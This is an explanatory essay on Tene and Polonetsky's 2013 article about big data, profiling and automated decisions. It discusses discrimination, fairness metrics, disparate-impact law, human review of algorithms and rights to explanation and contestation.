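# Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky's "Judged by the Tin Man": Individual Rights and Automated Decisions

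## The 2013 article: its authors, setting and main claim

*Judged by the Tin Man: Individual Rights in the Age of Big Data* (2013) is a law article by Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky about the decisions that businesses and governments make about people by analysing large amounts of data. By 2013 such analysis played a part in credit screening, insurance, hiring, policing and targeted advertising. Tene and Polonetsky thought that much of the public worry about computers judging people was misplaced, and they wanted critics to look at the people who decide what the computers are for.

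Big data means the collection and analysis of very large, varied and fast-growing data sets, often to find correlations nobody was looking for. An algorithm is a series of instructions that a computer follows, and "the machine" is Tene and Polonetsky's shorthand for algorithms that analyse big data. Profiling means using data about a person to evaluate or predict traits such as creditworthiness, health or behaviour. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Profiling and automated decisions often occur together, but a bank can profile an applicant and leave the decision to a loan officer, and a speed camera can trigger a fine without profiling anyone.

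### The authors and the Future of Privacy Forum

In 2013 Tene was an associate professor at the College of Management Haim Striks School of Law in Israel and a senior fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington. Polonetsky was the Forum's co-chair and director, and had been chief privacy officer at the online advertising company DoubleClick and then at AOL. A conference report by Littman, Swaney and Williams (2014), *The New Frontiers of Privacy Harm*, lists Tene in a post closer to industry, as a vice president of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, while still vice dean of the Israeli law school.

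Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum in 2008 as a non-profit, and companies have paid for much of its work. An early description by the Forum, copied on the Kantara Initiative's site, lists AOL, AT&T, Facebook, Google and Microsoft among about two dozen supporters. Polonetsky told a Senate committee in 2019 (*Consumer Perspectives*) that leading foundations and more than 150 companies supported the Forum. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists more than 220 member organisations and acknowledges grants from the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The Forum's published support levels run from $10,000 for start-ups and non-profits to $100,000 or more. The top level includes strategic guidance on public policy from the Forum's leaders.

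Tene and Polonetsky urged lawmakers to be lenient toward profiling while working with a body that many profiling companies funded. The funding doesn't show whether their argument is right, but it seems fair to look most closely at the points where the argument would spare those companies a burden. Tene and Polonetsky also proposed one burden for businesses, which was to disclose the factors behind their decisions.

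The article began as a talk that Tene gave on the big data panel at *The Technology of Privacy*, a conference in Boulder on 11 January 2013. Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, held the conference. The title slide has both men's names and the article's full title. The written version appeared later that year in the *Journal on Telecommunications and High Technology Law*, volume 11, pages 351 to 368. Students at the university founded the journal in 2001, and it is now called the *Colorado Technology Law Journal*. The university's repository lists the article under the new name, so readers may find it cited under either one.

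### Why big data strained privacy law

Tene and Polonetsky had already argued that privacy law was in trouble. Much of that law derives from the fair information practice principles, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development set out in guidelines in 1980. These include data minimisation, which permits an organisation to collect only the data it needs, and purpose limitation, which permits it to use those data only for the purpose it stated. Consent gives individuals a say, usually by letting them accept or decline a privacy policy.

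In *Big Data for All* (2013), a companion article, Tene and Polonetsky call data minimisation and purpose limitation "antithetical to big data". To minimise data, a collector has to know in advance which data are necessary. But big data analysts assume that more data yield finer conclusions, and they can't tell beforehand which items will matter. Purpose limitation is difficult for a similar reason, because much of the value lies in correlations that nobody anticipated when the data were collected.

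Tene and Polonetsky take an example from the *New York Times* about the American retailer Target. Target's statisticians studied the past purchases of women who had signed up for baby registries and found, for instance, that many had switched to unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. The company could use purchases of a group of such products to predict which other customers were pregnant and when they were due. Shoppers don't buy lotion to help a company make such predictions, so a strict purpose rule might well have stopped the analysis, which some readers will see as a point in the rule's favour.

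Consent also fails because people seldom read privacy policies and understand them even less. In the September 2013 workshop essay that opens the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data and Privacy Paper Collection*, Tene and Polonetsky add that people may also refuse uses of their data that would help them. For example, very few users agree to send browser crash reports, which Tene and Polonetsky attribute to a mistaken belief that others will do so.

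Tene and Polonetsky propose treating the fair information principles as a set of levers. Lawmakers would relax data minimisation and consent, and in exchange demand more transparency, more accuracy and better access for people to their own data. Protection would then come mostly after collection, when an organisation uses the data.

That trade looks good only if collection does little harm by itself and the benefits are large, and other scholars disputed both points. In *Why Collection Matters*, an essay in the same collection, Justin Brookman and G.S. Hans called surveillance a privacy harm in its own right. Paul Ohm, the law professor who had moderated Tene's panel in Boulder, questioned the benefits. He found some of them compelling, especially medical research, but wrote that the touted benefits were "often less significant than claimed and less necessary than assumed". Tene and Polonetsky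 replied that society does need criteria for ranking benefits, but that experts on energy, health or policing should do the ranking, because privacy regulators would otherwise end up regulating everything. They also suggested asking who gains from a project, what kind of gain it is and how certain it is, with doubtful gains counting for less. This is a sensible way to weigh a project, but it mostly addresses who should judge the benefits, rather than Ohm's complaint that many of them were overstated.

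Tene and Polonetsky's objection to European law follows from the same view. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed a General Data Protection Regulation. Its draft article on profiling gave people a right not to be subject to measures that significantly affect them and rest solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their health, reliability or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts, consent and measures allowed by law. A year later Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the bill, pressed for stricter wording. Tene and Polonetsky objected to these drafts because rules against profiling as such would restrict useful profiling as well as harmful profiling. The objection is weaker against the Commission's text, which let a company profile people as long as a human made the decision.

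In the September essay, Tene and Polonetsky saw risks in both European and American law. They described European law as forbidding data processing until someone shows a legal basis for it, which at the extreme "could stifle innovation". They warned that American law, with its few general limits, risked "a rude awakening to a reality of eerie surveillance".

### The Tin Man and the distraction argument

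The title comes from L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900). Baum's Tin Woodman was once a man of flesh, until a tinsmith had replaced so much of him with metal that no heart remained, and he sets out to ask the Wizard for a new one. A scoring algorithm is a judge of that sort. It can apply its rule flawlessly to a person's file and have no feeling at all for the person. Polonetsky uses the image in earnest in a post on the Future of Privacy Forum's site, *Big Data: Will We Be Judged By The Tin Man?*, which warns even enthusiasts about a surveillance society under "heartless algorithmic machines". (Baum's Woodman is in fact the gentlest character in the book. Believing that he has no heart to guide him, he takes great care not to hurt anything, which is close to what the authors ask of business.)

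Tene and Polonetsky raise this fear but then argue that it is misleading. They write in the post that "the focus on the machine is a distraction" from ethical questions about privacy, fairness and discrimination. The machine may worsen these problems, make them possible or merely reveal them, "but it is humans who must be held accountable".

The Target story illustrates the argument. Employees decided to predict which customers were pregnant, chose the baby registries as the sample to learn from, and approved sending baby coupons to customers whose scores suggested pregnancy. One of those customers was a teenager whose father had not known she was pregnant. The software found the link between pregnancy and buying lotion. Employees chose every step that a reader is likely to object to, and complaining that "the algorithm" went too far excuses all of them.

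Polonetsky also quotes a rival view in his post. Samir Chopra and Larry White write in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* that the "seeming autonomy" of such systems raises legal and philosophical questions as people deal with them without a human in between. Tene and Polonetsky can accept this and still hold that a company is responsible for what its software does, including results that no employee foresaw. The distraction argument seems right as a claim about blame.

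Tene and Polonetsky's argument is weaker as a guide to what the law should say, because they concede that the machine may make the problem worse. Prejudice in a scoring formula affects everyone who applies to the bank, not just the applicants one loan officer sees. If automation spreads a bad judgement that widely, or hides the reasons for it, then rules aimed at automation may be the most practical way to hold people accountable for it. Tene and Polonetsky partly admit this in *Big Data for All*, which lists automated decision-making as a separate concern, with effects on self-determination and choice as well as on discrimination.

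Tene and Polonetsky worried about heartless judgement, but also about how legislators might respond to it. In their post, they warn that "heavy-handed regulation" would "undoubtedly curtail highly beneficial activities", and they recommend "agreed-upon guidelines" for ethical data analysis and profiling. They say policymakers should devise these guidelines, but do not explain who would have to agree to them or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

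### Research on people, error and a divided public

Most of the later argument concerns discrimination and secrecy, but Tene and Polonetsky had other worries, including research on people that no ethics committee had approved. In the United States, a federal regulation known as the Common Rule requires committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) to approve federally funded research on human subjects. A company that experiments on its own customers with its own money usually falls outside the rule.

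The gap became a public controversy in 2014, when it emerged that Facebook had altered what some users saw to study whether emotions spread through a social network. Tene and Polonetsky took up the problem in a 2015 paper with Joseph Jerome, *Beyond the Common Rule*, and again in *Beyond IRBs* (2016). In the later paper they call federal funding "an arbitrary trigger for ethical review" and point out that researchers can't realistically get informed consent from the millions of people in a commercial database. They also set out what anyone designing a review process for companies would have to decide: which projects need review, who carries it out and at what stage, which principles apply, and whether review should extend to research that affects people without using personal data.

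They say yes on that last point and leave most of the rest open. The choice of reviewer looks like the hardest question. Outsiders may not trust a company's internal board, while an external board would need to see trade secrets and could not easily follow a project over time. Simson Garfinkel, in a paper connected with the same workshop (2017), doubted that self-regulation could work at all where one party holds most of the power, and recalled that its failure in the 1950s and 1960s had led to the federal rules. As late as 2020, Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues found it unclear in *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* whether IRBs should oversee big data research even in medicine.

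Error was another worry. An enormous data set can still be skewed. Smartphone location records, for example, describe only people who carry smartphones. Analysts also choose what to measure and which odd cases to throw out, and these choices are not visible in the finished score. Tene and Polonetsky cite danah boyd and Kate Crawford, who wrote that "working with Big Data is still subjective". This fits the distraction argument, since a person made each of those choices and could have made it differently.

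Tene and Polonetsky were also uneasy about personalisation's effect on public debate. Joseph Turow, whose book *The Daily You* they draw on, argues that companies sort people into categories and show each category different content, which eventually splits society into like-minded groups. Political micro-targeting similarly uses profiles to tell each small group of voters what it wants to hear, and voters can't hold a candidate to promises made to others that they never see. Turow wanted government to guarantee users full control over their data and the content they see. Tene and Polonetsky prefer lighter measures, most of which help one person at a time, and it is hard to see how giving people access to their own files would improve public debate.

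### The remedies in outline

In his post, Polonetsky says the guidelines should cover legal and technical means of obscuring data, and criteria for calling out conduct that is unethical even if lawful, as can happen when a postcode stands in for race. They should also cover categories of harm, including harms unrelated to privacy, and ways of giving people their own data in a form they can understand. Tene and Polonetsky's other main proposal is that businesses should have to disclose their decisional criteria, meaning the factors they consider in deciding about a person, while keeping secret the algorithm that combines those factors.

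## When sorting people by data becomes discrimination

In its neutral sense, discrimination means distinguishing between people and treating them differently. Any program that sorts people discriminates in this sense, and it is useful to a lender only because it does. The word also has a moral sense, and Tene and Polonetsky's argument depends on distinguishing the two.

People want some distinctions. *Taming the Golem* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2017) asks whether Porsche should have to post its catalogues to everyone regardless of income, and hardly anybody would say yes. People tolerate other distinctions, such as higher car insurance premiums for young drivers, and condemn a bank that rejects applicants because of their race. Software can find a useful correlation in all of these cases, but the correlation doesn't show whether the distinction is fair. "Judged by the Tin Man" (2013) concludes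 that nobody can rigorously separate ethical from unethical sorting by machines without a "comprehensive theory of discrimination that can be represented algorithmically". *Taming the Golem* adds the philosopher Robert Fullinwider's warning that people slide from "this distinguishes" to "this discriminates" to "this is wrong", and think they have made a moral argument.

Tene and Polonetsky use examples that people disagree about. Few object when a company advertises to women who subscribe to a pregnancy magazine, but many objected when Target worked out from customers' shopping baskets that they were pregnant. An employer might decline to interview a candidate after seeing a photograph of them drinking a beer. A travel agency might charge people more if they use a particular operating system, because it suggests that they are richer.

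Individual pricing can also track race. In 2015 ProPublica reporters found that The Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring course, depending on the customer's postcode. Asian Americans were nearly twice as likely as others to get a higher price, even in poorer areas. Tene and Polonetsky suggest that tutors may simply cost more where demand is high, which is possible, but they offer no evidence for it.

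Some of these cases may not need a theory of discrimination. Target didn't refuse anyone anything, and the complaint against it was mostly about privacy. American discrimination law has operated for decades without a comprehensive theory, by listing traits such as race and sex that may not count in employment, housing and credit. Tene and Polonetsky accept those laws and would apply them to software, so the lack of a theory matters mainly in pricing, advertising and other areas those laws don't cover.

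The argument is also dated in its assumption, natural in 2013, that a computer could apply only a moral rule that somebody had written out for it. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, can now discuss the beer photograph about as sensibly as most managers. But people still disagree about what the employer may do, and a model's ability to answer fluently doesn't give it the authority to decide for them.

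### Fairness definitions and base rates

Computer scientists have proposed definitions of fairness that a machine can apply. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2011 that a system should treat similar people similarly, though someone must still decide what counts as similar. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people who deserve a good outcome should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. Another standard, calibration, requires a given risk score to mean the same level of risk in every group.

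These definitions can conflict. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) recalls the best-known example, COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Yet COMPAS was calibrated. This is possible because the groups had different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group than of the other was rearrested.

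Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged as high risk | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that prove right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of later arrests that the tool catches | 60% | 60% |
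| Share of people not rearrested whom it flags anyway | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of future arrests in each. But people who would not be rearrested are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The last row follows from the others because the false-positive rate equals the share caught, times the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, times the ratio of people rearrested to people not rearrested. For group A that is 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) × (0.5/0.5), or 0.4. For group B the last ratio is 0.2/0.8, so the rate is 0.1.

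Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in a 2017 paper, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores at about the same time. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Base rates are also open to dispute, because arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A tool can therefore be calibrated to a skewed record.

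This work partly supports Tene and Polonetsky, since someone still has to decide which kind of error matters more. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, now treats fairness measures as warning signs at best. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not committed, and comparing error rates between groups can't show whether that is acceptable.

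### Proxies, *Griggs* and the retreat from enforcement

Race can still affect a decision when it is left out of the data. Tene and Polonetsky worry about masking, in which an organisation hides a forbidden distinction behind proxies, which are seemingly neutral factors correlated with a protected trait. The 2013 article's figure of a dozen factors illustrates this.

Suppose a lender considers 12 factors, such as a type of phone or a recent change of address. Each is present in 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and within each group the factors are independent of one another. The lender refuses anyone who has seven or more. Under the binomial distribution, this rule refuses about 67% of group A and 16% of group B, even though it never uses group membership.

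If the groups are the same size, guessing a person's group from a single factor is right 60% of the time, while guessing from the lender's cut-off, which combines 12 factors, is right about 75% of the time. Real factors usually overlap, so 12 of them would reveal less than this, but companies often have hundreds. A prejudiced lender could choose the factors on purpose, but a well-meaning one could also arrive at the same rule by training software on past decisions.

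Under American law, a rule that is neutral on its face has a disparate impact if it produces unequal results for protected groups. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had openly kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department of a plant in North Carolina. When the Civil Rights Act made that illegal, the company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on two general tests for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company could not show that either requirement predicted job performance. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act also bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show a business need for them.

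An employer who used the 12-factor rule for hiring would accept group A at about 40% of the rate for group B. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. The employer would then have to show that the factors predict job performance, and could still lose if a less harmful method would work as well. This test is better suited to masking than one based on motive, because nobody has to prove what the employer intended. But the doctrine mainly covers employment, housing and credit, so it would not help most customers who pay more because of personalized pricing.

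The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment law, withdrew guidance that year. The Education Department dropped its own rule in July 2026, with immediate effect and no public comment. Only the government could enforce that rule, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under regulations of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission also cut back its use of disparate impact in August, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026).

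In October 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that blanket bans on hiring people with records could disproportionately exclude Black and Hispanic applicants. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a further proposal, sent to the White House for review, to scrap decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the 1978 ones that contain the 80% test.

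Congress wrote the rule from *Griggs* into the employment statute in 1991, so the agencies can't repeal it, and workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software had a disparate impact on them. Illinois amended its civil rights law in 2024 to cover employers whose use of AI has a discriminatory effect.

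Private suits are a weak substitute, however, because an applicant whom the 12-factor rule turns down sees only one refusal and cannot see the pattern. The data that could reveal patterns may also become scarcer. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the yearly workforce reports that have helped guide its investigations since 1966.

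### Whether the machine is only as bad as its users

Tene and Polonetsky hold that a machine's discrimination is no more or less legitimate than that of the people who use it. This fits their view that talk of the machine is a distraction, and in some cases the claim is plainly right. They cite a field experiment on the rental site Airbnb, where hosts themselves decided which requests to accept. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with names such as Tamika or Darnell than guests with identical profiles and names such as Kristen or Brad.

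Online advertising is harder to classify. In 2013 the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for more than 2,000 names of real people on Google and on the Reuters site, which carried Google's adverts. Many of the adverts came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sold background reports. On the Reuters site, 60% of the company's adverts for names given mostly to Black babies contained the word "arrest", against 48% for names given mostly to white babies. The adverts containing "arrest" appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name.

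Sweeney could not tell who was responsible. Instant Checkmate might have written different adverts for different names, although it told Sweeney that it hadn't. Google's software learned from clicks which version of an advert earned more, so the results might also have reflected the habits of the people searching. Tene and Polonetsky describe the clicks explanation as Sweeney's conjecture but then treat it as settled, calling Google's service "a mirror placed in front of a biased society". In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested Google's adverts with simulated users who were identical except for gender. Google showed an advert for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 to the male users 1,852 times and to the female users 318 times, and the researchers could not tell why either.

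Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues learned more in 2019 by buying job adverts on Facebook themselves and giving every one the same target audience. Facebook showed their adverts for lumber jobs to an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, their adverts for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female, and their adverts for jobs at taxi companies to one that was 75% Black. The researchers also ran adverts with pictures so faint that software could detect them but people couldn't. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's system was predicting who would be interested rather than responding to users' reactions to the pictures.

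Taken literally, then, the claim about users is false, because Facebook's system distinguished between people by race or sex even though these advertisers did not. Tene and Polonetsky could still reasonably reply that Facebook's managers chose to send adverts to the people most likely to respond, and that whoever chooses the objective is accountable for the results. The US Justice Department took much the same view. In a 2022 settlement, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to build a system that would bring the audience for housing adverts closer to the mix of people the advertiser had targeted.

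Basileal Imana and colleagues tested that system in 2025 and found that it reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget showed housing adverts to fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it measured how evenly Meta spread the adverts and set no minimum for how many people saw them. Holding the right company to account also required defining what that company had to do.

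Hiring tools built on language models spread responsibility even more widely. The employer chooses the tool, another company trains the model, and the model learns from text written by millions of people. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 fictitious CVs for entry-level jobs. The models favoured women and gave lower scores to Black men with comparable qualifications. An's team estimated that this could change otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

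Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found a different pattern after adding realistic details to the instructions, such as the company's name and an order to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date. Even so, an employer probably can't rely on a bias test that someone else ran with different instructions.

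Passing a bias test would not show that the tool works, either. A tool that picked people at random would pass most bias audits. Narayanan writes that sellers of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether their products predict performance at work. Journalists found that one video-interview tool raised a candidate's score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. *Griggs* requires an employer whose test has unequal results to show that the test measures something relevant to the job, so it is a pity that disparate-impact enforcement is shrinking now.

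### Human judgement as a safeguard

A common legal response to biased software is to put a person in charge of the final decision. Tene and Polonetsky doubt that this helps, and remark that "the ultimate 'black box' is the one we have in our heads". They point out that mortgage lenders adopted automated risk profiles partly because loan officers had treated borrowers unequally.

Later evidence on mortgages gives them some support. Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers of equal risk. At online lenders that relied on algorithms, the gap was smaller for some government-insured loans but about the same for loans that the large federal mortgage companies guaranteed, so automation seems to have reduced the gap in only part of the market.

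Their other example comes from schools in Broward County, Florida, where Black pupils were half as likely as white pupils to be in gifted programmes. Teachers and parents chose which children to put forward for an IQ test, and they tended to overlook able Black and Hispanic children. The county then gave every child a standard screening test. Tene and Polonetsky, relying on a newspaper account, say that this eliminated the gap. David Card and Laura Giuliano, the economists who studied the change, reported a more modest result, with large increases in the number of Black and Hispanic pupils placed in the programmes.

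Broward is good evidence against leaving a decision to personal referrals, but we can learn little from it about big data. The county gave everyone a short test with a fixed purpose, followed by an individual IQ test, and did not use software to search the children's records for correlations.

Most research on people who supervise algorithms is discouraging. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for such supervision and found little evidence that people can provide it. People often defer to software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain people recommended for release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants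 than on white defendants with the same score.

More recent studies mostly agree. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, though the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs with the help of a simulated AI. Without it, or with an unbiased version, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. That result counts against the view that humans are the main source of prejudice.

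Human review can reduce racial disparities in decisions informed by an algorithm. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied a child-welfare office near Pittsburgh where staff see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family. If staff had followed the score alone, the gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. By using their own judgement, they reduced it to 9%. The staff told the researchers that they looked at the whole case and made allowances for what the tool left out.

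Tene and Polonetsky are right that adding a person does not cure bias, but they compare machines with people and leave out the most common arrangement, a person deciding with a machine's advice. For that arrangement, Green recommends shifting the burden to the institution. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. This puts responsibility on the people who decide to use the machine, as Tene and Polonetsky want, and requires them to justify that decision before anyone is harmed.

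## Disclosing the criteria of a decision, and the right to challenge it

Tene and Polonetsky feared that a lender or insurer would score people by secret criteria and call the criteria trade secrets if anyone asked. A rejected applicant couldn't dispute the result because she wouldn't know what produced it. In *Big Data for All*, they call this "a Kafkaesque machinery that manipulates lives based on opaque justifications". The applicant's position resembles that of Joseph K. in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested without being told the charge and spends a year trying to learn it, but is executed before he does.

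Tene and Polonetsky propose a duty to disclose the criteria behind decisions, though not the algorithms. They add that people should be able to challenge binding determinations of their legal rights. The paper gives due process only a few sentences and draws on the law professor Danielle Citron, whose *Technological Due Process* (2008) was about government software. In Colorado, for example, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's public benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails so they could tell claimants how the software had reached a decision.

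The idea is harder to apply to business. The due process clauses of the American constitution bind governments, and a claimant who qualifies for a benefit has a legal right to it, whereas nobody has a legal right to a loan. Read literally, the 2013 wording therefore offers little to most people whom companies score. To fill this gap, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued in *Big Data and Due Process* (2014) that people whom private companies judge, often secretly, should have rights similar to those in court, such as the rights to review the evidence, be heard and appeal.

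### The case for disclosure

*Big Data for All* makes a fuller argument than the 2013 article, based partly on deterrence. A company that had to publish its criteria might hesitate to use race, a medical condition or data about children. This could work even if few customers read the list. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the EEOC that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An honest list of criteria would have included age and sex, and it seems very unlikely that the company would have published that.

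Tene and Polonetsky also want people to be able to check inferences. Privacy law has long let people correct their data, but a lender can draw a false conclusion from accurate data, for instance by treating someone who moves often for work as unreliable.

Tene and Polonetsky then compare automated decisions to forensic evidence. In *Melendez-Diaz* (2009), prosecutors had relied on laboratory certificates stating that a substance was cocaine, and the government argued that neutral scientific tests did not need the same scrutiny as a witness's memories. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the defendant, Melendez-Diaz, had a right to question the analysts. They want any citizen to have a similar right to confront decisions about them. But Melendez-Diaz already knew what the certificates said and had no chance to test them, so the analogy supports a stronger right than the right to see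 a list of criteria.

Tene and Polonetsky place the duty to disclose the criteria on whoever draws conclusions from the data. If an employer rejects candidates because of what it finds on a social network, the employer, not the network, has to explain the decision.

### What a rejected applicant learns

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of yearly income, adds four points for each year at their current address, subtracts two for each missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant earns $38,000, has two years at her current address on record, and has missed one payment. She scores 38 + 8 − 2 = 44, so the lender turns her down.

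The lender could give her a list of its criteria, its formula, or a counterfactual explanation (what would have had to be different about her for the decision to change).

| The lender discloses | The applicant learns |
|---|---|
| The list of criteria | Income, time at her address and missed payments counted |
| A counterfactual | She would have passed with 18 more months at her address |
| The formula | She was six points short; $6,000 more income would also have been enough, but a clean payment record would not |

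Suppose that she has really lived there for five years and the lender's record is wrong. Her correct score is 38 + 20 − 2 = 56, so she should have got the loan. The list gives her a reason to check the record, but she can't tell from it whether the error decided the case. If the lender's mistake had instead been to record the missed payment, she would have received the same list, but correcting the mistake would have raised her score only to 46, still too low for the loan.

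The counterfactual does help her, because the three missing years are more than the 18 months she needed. But this is partly luck, since the lender could just as truthfully have told her that she needed $6,000 more income, and then she would have learned nothing about her address.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) discusses the distinction between an appeal and "recourse", which computer scientists use to mean advice on how to get a different result next time. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct. The applicant in this case has a faulty record, so she needs an appeal. Telling her to wait 18 months would be useless, since she has already waited three years.

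### Where a list falls short

An accurate list can also look harmless when its factors are proxies for race, like the 12 neutral factors in the earlier lending example.

Strandburg points out in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) that machine-learning models often combine large numbers of factors in complicated ways. A year at an address is always worth four points in the lender's formula, but in a complex model it might help one applicant and hurt another, depending on hundreds of other details, so neither would learn much from a list of the factors. Strandburg says companies and agencies can still explain a good deal about how they designed a tool, what it does and how they use it. That information may be more useful to a regulator than to the person who was turned down, and Strandburg concedes that it is still hard to tell whether a complex model will work in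 unusual cases.

Companies also warn that applicants will game any criteria they know. The objection has some force for factors that people can easily fake, but much less for missed payments, because an applicant who starts paying on time to improve her score is doing what the lender wants.

The most awkward problem is that people may not use the right. Tene and Polonetsky admit that earlier access rights left most people "largely oblivious", and that few people have the means to pursue transparency for its own sake. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of the law as reasons people don't go to court. They also cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's decision, many had trouble, often because they couldn't find instructions or never got an answer. The best reply is that publishing the list of criteria can still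 act as a deterrent, since journalists, regulators and rival companies can read it even if applicants don't.

### Evidence instead of explanation

A more radical answer is to let people test the decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes giving rejected applicants 30 days to request access to the version of the software that scored them. They could then submit up to 50 altered applications to see how the score changes. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old woman scores 0.42 on a hiring screen with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference.

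According to the EEOC's complaint, an applicant whom iTutorGroup's software had rejected applied again with a later birth date and was offered an interview. The borrower with the wrong address record could run a similar test. She would enter five years, see a score of 56, and have her proof without seeing the formula.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases from 19 countries. In the cases that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109, and people who got none won 1 of 11. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

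These figures can't show that access helps claimants win. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and that claimants with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also coded every case alone, and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with good cases are more likely to be able to do. A second table gives 13 finished cases without evidence instead of 11. The argument that people need some way to check a decision doesn't depend on these figures.

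Stewart notes that American fair housing groups have sent out matched testers since 1968, and says that the limit of 50 tests would prevent gaming and protect the model. That is plausible for a model with hundreds of factors, but three tests would be enough to reveal the formula of the lender above. They would show that one more year at the address adds four points, one more missed payment subtracts two, and $1,000 more income adds one. Anyone using such a simple formula would soon lose the secret, which seems acceptable because a formula with three ordinary factors can hardly be worth much. A worse risk is that a company might program its software to give fairer results during tests, which Stewart would counter with unannounced audits and penalties.

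### The European right to an explanation

European law already included part of Tene and Polonetsky's proposal when they made it. A 1995 directive let people learn the logic of automated decisions about them, subject to trade secret protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years about how much disclosure this required. The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

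A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the European judges what the company had to tell her.

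In paragraphs 58 to 62 of its judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company should find a simple way to explain its reasons or criteria, and cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges added that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

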